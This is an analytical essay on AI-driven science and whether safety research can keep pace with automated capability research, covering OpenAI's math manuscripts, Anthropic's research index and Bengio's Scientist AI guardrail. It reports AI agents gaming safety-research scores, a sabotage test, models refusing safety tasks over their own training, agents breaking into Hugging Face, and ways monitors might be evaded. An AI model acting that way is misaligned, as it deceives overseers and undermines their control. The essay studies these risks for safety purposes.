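On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model in 722 manuscripts, organised into 372 groups. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased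 frontier AI model*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

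By late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If each group has one main result, that is roughly 156 results, which leaves 216 without a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs may contain serious errors. If an expert needed a week for each of the 216, checking them all would take one person more than four years, compared with about 27 days of thinking time by the model for the same results.

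Even when a proof is written in Lean, a person has to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The team found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October the company claimed another result on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

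Despite these issues, the 722 manuscripts are the best evidence so far that AI can produce discoveries in large numbers. A field can benefit from a hundred correct results even if others are wrong. The model's success rate is harder to determine. Comparing the 372 groups with the 4,000 problems suggests about one in eleven, but a group may answer several problems, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems the model failed to solve.

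### Output without understanding

In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may slow scientific progress even as output grows. They note that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the measures of progress they consider stayed flat or fell. They think human understanding limits science the way a toll booth limits traffic on a road, where adding lanes before the booth only makes the queue longer.

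Kapoor and Narayanan see two ways for AI to make this worse. First, it makes errors easier to make. They have found one common mistake, testing a model on data that overlap with its training data, in hundreds of papers across about 30 fields. Second, AI could lead scientists to keep a bad theory for longer by making its predictions more accurate. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth kept adding circles to their model to fit the planets' movements. With AI, they could have fitted those movements even better and had less reason to look for a different theory.

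OpenAI's manuscripts give this argument some support. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read its paper on one of his favourite problems and said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Much of a proof's value also lies in understanding it, because its methods often help to solve other problems.

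But people can use many results without fully understanding them. A drug can help patients even if nobody knows why it works, and biologists use AlphaFold's structures without being able to follow how it predicts them. The long record of rising output and slow progress also has other possible causes, such as ideas getting harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that counting papers exaggerates AI's contribution, but they have not shown that AI has reduced the number of discoveries.

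### From discoveries to technologies

Google DeepMind agrees that testing is now the slow stage. Research agents make ideas and candidate solutions easy to produce, but testing them still takes laboratories, staff and time, and in most fields the gap between the two is widening. The company's view deserves some weight because it sells research agents and has little reason to exaggerate this problem. It proposes opening public laboratories to more outside researchers and building automated ones. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated facilities. Such laboratories suit only some fields, and robots cannot make a cell line grow faster.

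There is good evidence that scientists who use AI write more papers and growing evidence that AI makes discoveries, but hardly any yet that usable technologies are arriving much sooner. The AI-designed sarbecovirus vaccine has not yet been shown to work, more than four years after its trial began. GPT-5's cheaper recipe for making proteins is closer to use, but only for laboratories that use this method. The evidence is scarce partly because little time has passed. A drug that an agent proposed in 2025 would normally still be years from approval, even if the agent had saved its inventors a decade.

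Benjamin Jones proposes a way to measure how much bottlenecks limit progress. Researchers would choose an outcome, such as a working drug for one kind of cancer, and list every task it requires. They would then measure how well and how cheaply AI and people do each task, and vary the effort put into particular tasks to see how much the outcome changes. PaperBench, an existing test, does part of this for AI research. It splits the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 steps that can be marked separately, and the best AI in 2025 completed 21% of the work.

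A funder could settle the question by giving the best research agents to a random half of several hundred teams, with equal budgets for all. It would record how long each stage took and count the findings that independent laboratories reproduced and the products that reached users, per dollar and per year. If the teams with AI wrote twice as many papers but produced no more reproducible findings, Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion would look right. If they produced twice as many reproducible findings but no more products, the bottleneck would lie in trials, factories and adoption. Keeping the other half away from AI for several years would be difficult, so the funder might have to compare early access with late access, and repeat the comparison as the models improved.

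## Whether safety research can keep pace when AI research is automated

Like most other AI research, much AI safety research is done on computers, so AI could speed up both the work that makes systems more capable and the work that makes them safe. The danger depends largely on which speeds up more.

Suppose human researchers need 12 months to build an AI that can carry out large cyberattacks on its own, and 10 months to develop a safeguard that reliably stops it. If both projects start on the same day, the safeguard is ready two months early. Now suppose AI makes capability research four times faster and safety research twice as fast. The capability then takes three months and the safeguard five, which leaves a two-month exposure window even though safety research has sped up.

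With these starting times, the safeguard is ready in time only if the speed-up in safety research is at least 10/12, or 83%, of that in capability research. If capability research goes four times faster, safety research has to go about 3.3 times faster. Delays add up when each safeguard builds on the last. The capability team would finish six such steps in month 18, and the safety team in month 30. Waiting two months before using each new model to build the next would stop the gap from growing. That wait is at the lower end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

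Cotton-Barratt calls the extra resources needed to be safe at each level of capability the "safety tax". Measured in research time, the tax in this example starts at 83%, because the safeguard takes 10 months for every 12 months of capability work. After automation, the safeguard takes five months for every three of capability work, which raises the tax to 167%. Both kinds of research are faster, but safety now takes twice as long relative to capability, so a company in a race has more reason to skip it.

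The safety tax can also change as AI becomes more capable. It is probably low for systems too weak to do much harm. It would rise once AI can speed up capability research and hide its faults from testers, but people can't yet rely on its safety work. It could fall once AI does safety research that people have good reason to trust.

### How much of AI research AI already does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to fully autonomous work (AL5). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, when more than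 90% of the work was at AL3 or above but none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. But AL3 and AL4 differ mainly in how closely people direct the work, so some of the rise may come from staff giving Claude longer assignments and checking on it less often.

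Even an accurate index would measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude's help with other tasks would add to that. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, estimates that AI makes its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

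The company's output of code has risen much more. In the second quarter of 2026 its engineers shipped about eight times as much code as in 2024, though The Decoder describes the real gain in productivity as unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

Outsiders have little to check these figures against. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February risk report, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI research could accelerate a great deal before AI does all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the trend, and that nearly all of it comes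 from what companies choose to publish.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, don't solve this problem. One of them, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Research at the company has not sped up nearly as much.

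### Whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself

Automating all of AI research would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the conditions that would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI's own contribution is enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

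Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computers that go into research, so each tripling of efficiency has taken about a tripling of research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to it. If 7 more points made AI useful enough to triple research effort again, progress would continue at a steady pace with the same staff and computers. If 7 points more than tripled research effort, progress would accelerate.

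This works out to about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Anthropic appears to be below that level. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a survey this year, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If research is going less than twice as fast, as the August risk report implies, the gain is at most about 4% a point.

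These averages could hide a recent change. If a twofold gain had come entirely from the last four points, each would have added more than 15%, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which it grows tenfold. If that estimate were right and research effort still only tripled, each unit of effort would achieve about twice as much, and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% figure. In a note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

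An acceleration could also be temporary. AI might improve only some of the algorithms a model depends on, leaving the others as the bottleneck, or one kind of algorithm might reach its natural limit. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A spurt could still be dangerous, because in the earlier example a single fourfold speed-up makes a safeguard arrive late, whether or not the speed-up continues.

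### Safety research that a computer can score

Anthropic has tested whether AI can do safety research by itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

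Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work on the same failure at once. Each reads earlier research, chooses a method, writes a short paper explaining it and trains a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents share their findings before they try again. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero however well it does on the others. A method also fails if it makes the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

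The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their leading methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had written a paper on one of the ten problems, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

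The people could not test and revise their ideas, though, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. So Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI. The comparison is more informative about cost. Five agents running for 48 hours use about $960 worth of AI, not counting the chips for training, and one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours. AI has made it cheap to try many solutions to problems that a computer can score.

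Safety research also has to keep up with models more capable than the ones doing it. In another experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit, and the audit covered only the ten known failures.

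Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, and others disguised training data that imitated the benchmark. None of the methods the researchers put forward came from cheating. The researchers caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

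### Research that people have to judge

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and their co-authors tested AI on research that can't be scored automatically. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

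*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with two papers. One, partly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives differ from its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of AI use and access to powerful chips.

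The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, many of them close to the authors' own, but gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Separate AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents only added caveats, although they needed to start again.

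The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failure was probably not unique to Claude.

Chen's successful agents and Kirgis's unsuccessful ones ran on the same model, and both wrote code and ran tests competently. Chen's agents could use a score to see which ideas were worth pursuing, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves. This suggests that AI speeds up work that people can measure, whether on safety or capability.

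AI's judgement may be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well human researchers and Claude make decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the people half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. This suggests that the result of the shadow evaluations may not last. It doesn't contradict that result, because choosing the next step in a project is easier than running a project for a week.

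### Whether AI does safety research faithfully

An AI that wanted to protect its successors from human control could do poor safety research on purpose. It might put a subtle bug in a monitoring tool or corrupt the data used to train the next model. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test for this, in which the institute simulated a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it work on the behaviour and independence of hypothetical future models.

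AISI found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Opus 4.5. This is mildly reassuring, but companies now use more capable models. When asked, the tested models could also tell many of the safety scenarios from ordinary work, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use. A sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do some safety tasks, sometimes because they were concerned about taking part in their own training. If models refuse safety work more often than capability work, safety research falls behind even if no model sabotages it. Developers can probably fix this through further training, since they can see when a model refuses.

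People can check only a tiny part of what research agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, out of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags around 100,000 records a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 to people. Nearly all the oversight therefore comes from other AI systems, and its quality depends on whether those systems can detect bad research.

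### Why safety may be harder to speed up

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because success is harder to measure. Improvements in coding can be measured by how many tests a model's code passes, but a model that stops lying in tests may have become honest or may have learned to recognise the tests. Safety failures can also take longer to discover. Engineers notice that a capability improvement doesn't work when they try to use it, but a faulty safeguard may look fine until it is needed.

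Chen and colleagues also note that their agents could try so many ideas because each took half an hour to train. More serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days. If a single trial takes three days, five agents can complete about 50 in a month, a third of what the agents in the experiment completed in two days. Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, although their results are the best evidence that AI can speed up safety research.

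Slow checking may not put safety research at a disadvantage, because parts of capability research are also slow to check. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that agents will find it relatively hard to improve pretraining, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. Agents should do better at finding good prompts or improving the software around a finished model, where each idea is cheap to test. Some safety work is also cheap to test and has measurable results, such as finding security flaws or training a model to refuse disguised requests.

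Safety research may also need less computing power, which would make it less vulnerable to a shortage of chips. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI itself was driving. The higher share might mean that AI does a larger share of safety work than of other research, or only that a few enormous training runs, mostly for capability, account for much of the total. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort on safety.

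Both kinds of research have easy and hard parts, as the reply shows, but the proportions may differ. Suppose AI speeds up tenfold any work that a computer can score, but doesn't help at all with work that people have to judge. The table applies this assumption to the capability and the safeguard from the first example.

| Project | Work a computer can score | Work people have to judge | Time without AI | Time with AI |
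|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | 10 months | 2 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Safeguard | 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 4.6 months |

Capability research runs four times faster and safety research about 2.2 times faster, so the safeguard arrives nearly seven weeks late. The AI is equally good at both kinds of project, and the difference comes entirely from how much of each depends on human judgement. If researchers had a benchmark that could replace two of the safeguard's four months of human judgement, the safeguard would take 2.8 months and be ready in time. But the benchmark would have to measure the real problem, or agents would quickly produce safeguards that scored well but didn't work.

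Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a score. If most of it comes from improving scores, capability research could speed up several times over, even with agents that still fail shadow evaluations. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The safety problems that matter most for existential risk, such as a capable model that hides its goals, are among the hardest to score. On present evidence, safety research will probably keep pace on failures that people already understand but fall behind on those they don't.

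### Measuring the two speeds

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies separately track how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research. The simplest way is to ask staff on both kinds of team, though their answers would have the weaknesses that METR describes. A better way is to give AI to a random half of a company's safety and capability projects and record how long every project takes.

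The experiment would need a reliable way to tell when a safety project has succeeded. One team could secretly train faults into copies of a model, such as a habit of sabotaging code when it detects no monitoring. Other teams, some using AI and some not, would then try to find and remove the faults, and the first team would know which ones remained. Companies could compare how much AI speeds up this work with how much it speeds up capability projects of similar difficulty. In the example, safeguards would be keeping pace if the speed-up for safety were at least 83% of the speed-up for capability. If teams with AI finished sooner and scored better on public benchmarks but left more of the planted faults in place, the apparent progress on safety would be an illusion. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a bad result would be stronger evidence than a good one.

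## Whether scientific ability can be built without general ability or goals

Safety research could keep pace with AI more easily if the AI that speeds up medicine did not also speed up AI development. This would be possible if systems that know only one field could do useful science. People could then advance vaccines and pathogen detection without advancing the rest of AI. A related hope is that even a broadly capable AI could do science without goals of its own, which would give people less reason to fear losing control of it. Steering research towards protection works best if both hopes come true, but either could come true without the other.

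Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a design for a scientific AI without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most accidents of that kind. AlphaFold knows about little except proteins and has no goals in the world. The proposed "Scientist AI" would be broadly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could do almost nothing except answer questions.

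Narrow models are the simpler option, and they already exist. AlphaMissense, for example, only classifies genetic variants. If it makes a mistake, a scientist gets a wrong label, which an experiment can correct. Bengio and colleagues point out that most investigations stay within one field, so specialised models may be enough for now, or may at least help human researchers. For problems that need more breadth, they suggest distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model might inherit some of the larger one's ability to generalise while knowing only the relevant science. Each laboratory would then need to use only the small model, but somebody would still have to build the larger one first.

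### How a Scientist AI would work

The design has two main parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. The world model starts with data and proposes theories in the form of statements about causes and effects. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−L) × (probability of the data if the theory is true)

where L is the length of the theory in bits. Shorter theories therefore start with an advantage. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, unless they help it to explain the data. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to count against theories that contain a hidden agenda, because the agenda would add length without improving the fit.

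The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It does this by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the data)

Suppose two theories explain a drug's early results equally well, but a high dose has a 40% chance of damaging the liver under one and a 2% chance under the other. The average is 21%, while a system that settled on a single theory might report 2% and miss the danger. Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice a neural network would learn to approximate the average, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

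The system would also treat a published claim as evidence rather than fact. When a paper reports that a drug works, the system would take as observed only that somebody wrote this. One possible explanation is that the drug works; others are error, wishful thinking and fraud. An ordinary language model learns to predict what people would write next, which is a different skill from judging whether they are right.

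To plan research, the system would look for experiments that best separate the remaining theories. An experiment can't separate two theories that predict the same result. If two theories are equally likely, and one gives a positive result a 90% chance while the other gives it 10%, a single run leaves one theory at 90% and removes just over half of the uncertainty, measured in bits. People would then run or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data. Another copy of the Scientist AI would check proposed experiments for danger.

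Training gives such a system no reward for what happens after it answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, whereas reinforcement learning can reward an agent for changing its surroundings. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan. And each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the initial weights, so the system has no freedom to choose answers based on their effects.

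Self-fulfilling predictions are an exception. If a widely trusted AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either forecast would be correct, so the AI could steer events by choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the AI what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. This removes the choice, but the answer may turn out wrong once people have read it.

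### Using it to check other AI

Companies are building agents anyway, so Bengio also wants to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action breaks the safety rules under at least one plausible reading of them. It would block the action if that chance were too high.

The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might evade it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all. One reason is that the guardrail can only assess a project, not carry it out. But a company that used both would have to pay for two highly capable systems while its rivals paid for one.

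Small risks can also add up. If a guardrail allows actions that each have a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, and the risks are independent, 10,000 such actions have a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. Anthropic's internal agents took far more actions than that in August alone. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger danger, and suggest that developers might set a total risk budget.

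The same paper offers a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It defines a predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. The result is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All the predictors that training might start from can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

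The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on the two numbers, which nobody can compute directly in practice, according to the paper. The paper argues that R should be tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10^(−20,000).

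But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimated the danger of emotional manipulation might make all 10,000 errors together, and if the errors always occurred together, the share would be 1%. The paper presents its figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar overall accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

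Other researchers would add more protection. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes giving the guardrail a range of harm estimates instead of one. The guardrail would act on the highest estimate, and could defer a decision as well as allow or refuse an action. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls. These additions make sense because the mathematical result does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by poor data.

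### What LawZero has done so far

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero plans to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada has promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, a total of more than C$310 million.

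Important parts of the design are unfinished. When Bengio and his co-authors proposed it in 2025, researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular fields. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but does not give a complete algorithm for it. Bengio is now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*. The theory partly supports that view, but does not settle whether such a system would also be good at science.

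### Why research may need an agent

Much of research is practical work, such as finding out why an instrument gives strange readings, changing the plan when a reagent fails, or deciding after a month that an approach is hopeless. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that AI scientists will need to reason over days to months, test hypotheses with software and laboratory experiments, and learn from results that are sparse, late and noisy. Because each biological test is slow and only partly informative, the choice of the next test matters a great deal.

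Because laboratories compete, most will probably choose an agent if it can finish in a day what takes a question-answering system and its human partners a week.

A research agent needs a goal, but the goal could be limited. A chess program tries to win but has no goals outside the game, and a research agent might similarly aim only to complete one experiment. The danger comes from training an agent on long, varied projects and rewarding it for success, because it may learn to pursue the reward by any available means. The Anthropic agents that cheated at safety research and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were both trying to raise a score. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in recent incidents also coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

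Bengio proposes separating prediction from action. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a separate program that people can inspect runs searches and uses tools, and a guardrail withholds answers that seem too risky. The predictor can still learn from experiments. If it gave a drug a high chance of working and the drug fails, the failure becomes data for the next question or the next round of training. By contrast, a system that earns a reward whenever a drug appears to work may learn to make drugs appear to work even when they don't. The slow, noisy feedback that Zitnik describes could serve as either data or a reward.

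This is a good answer to the claim that learning from the world requires goals, but it doesn't show that a predictor and a separate program could match an agent at research. The 2026 paper leaves the design of full agents for later, and its safety result doesn't cover them.

A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which step would best achieve a goal, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and say preventing it will take laws and security as well as technical safeguards. A Scientist AI would therefore protect people better against accidents than against deliberate misuse by its users.

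### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, studied whether science models could become dangerous agents. It worried that training a model to do well at many scientific tasks might make it pursue objectives of its own, or that people might turn a passive model into an agent. The team found no model that could do research independently. AlphaFold and similar models did not seem very risky in themselves, because they suggested leads for scientists to investigate rather than proposing new theories.

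The team also tested whether GPT-4 could design experiments, such as one to find the main causes of antibiotic resistance. Its first designs were impractical, but they improved greatly when the team told it to propose several, criticise them and choose the best. The team then wrote a series of prompts in advance, so that nobody could correct the model along the way. GPT-4 chose a hypothesis about the placebo effect and proposed an experiment to test it.

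Another experiment used a puzzle psychologists developed for children, in which a machine lights up when at least one of the objects on it belongs to a hidden category. In the simulated version, GPT-4 saw four demonstrations and could then run up to ten tests before it said which of nine objects belonged. When it kept informal notes, it classified every object correctly in 1 of 25 trials. When it devised its own structured format for the notes, it succeeded in 3, a difference that could easily be chance. When the team gave it the best of those formats from the start, it succeeded in 11. GPT-4 had received no extra scientific training, and better notes would help with almost any long task.

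One member of the team later said that autonomous research seemed more like general problem-solving than they had thought, so a powerful general model might be more likely to become capable of it than a dedicated science model. They still thought science was special because a new finding can discredit much of what a model learned in training. Later developments fit this change of mind, though models have improved greatly since then and GPT-4's scores are now of historical interest.

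### Which systems produce results now

Many of the prominent results since 2025 have come from general models. The table compares some of them with AlphaFold.

| Result | System | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Structures of more than 200 million proteins | AlphaFold, a narrow model | Chose how to use the structures |
| Drugs that blocked liver fibrosis in cells | Google's AI co-scientist, built on general language models | Set the goal and tested the drugs |
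| A possible treatment for an eye disease | FutureHouse's Robin, a group of language-model agents | Ran the laboratory experiments |
| A cheaper way to make proteins | GPT-5, a general model, with a robotic laboratory | Handled some materials and improved the protocol |
| 722 mathematics manuscripts | An unreleased OpenAI frontier model | Supplied the problems and checked some results |

In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, announced Robin, a system of AI agents. The agents searched the literature, proposed treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, and analysed the experimental data. They identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate. Like the co-scientist's drugs, it did well in tests on cells. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind also starts from a general language model and adapts it to biology.

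Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but that evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. Funding also affects which systems are used. The richest AI companies sell general models and use them for science, so the record might look much the same even if narrow models produced more discoveries per dollar.

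Narrow models also remain valuable inside general systems. An agent that needs a protein's structure, for example, can call AlphaFold instead of predicting it itself. The evidence suggests that narrow models are very good at predictions where plenty of data exist, while general models are better at connecting ideas from different papers, choosing hypotheses and deciding what to do next. Research that needs only such predictions doesn't require general AI, but running a whole project probably does.

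### What this means for spillover

A narrow model for detecting new pathogens should have much lower spillover than a general research agent. If spillover were 0.1 for the narrow model and 0.8 for the general agent, the countermeasure's four-month head start in the earlier example would shorten the exposure window by 3.6 months with the narrow model but only 0.8 months with the general agent. These spillover values are made up, but they show how much the choice of system could matter.

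A vaccine team that rents an existing general-purpose agent adds a little to the revenue of the agent's developer, whereas a funder who pays to train a more capable agent may speed up the whole field of AI. This favours spending on narrow models, laboratory time and datasets for protective work, and using general models that companies have already built. A narrow model can be dangerous even if it does little to advance AI in general, since one that designs viruses could help an attacker directly.

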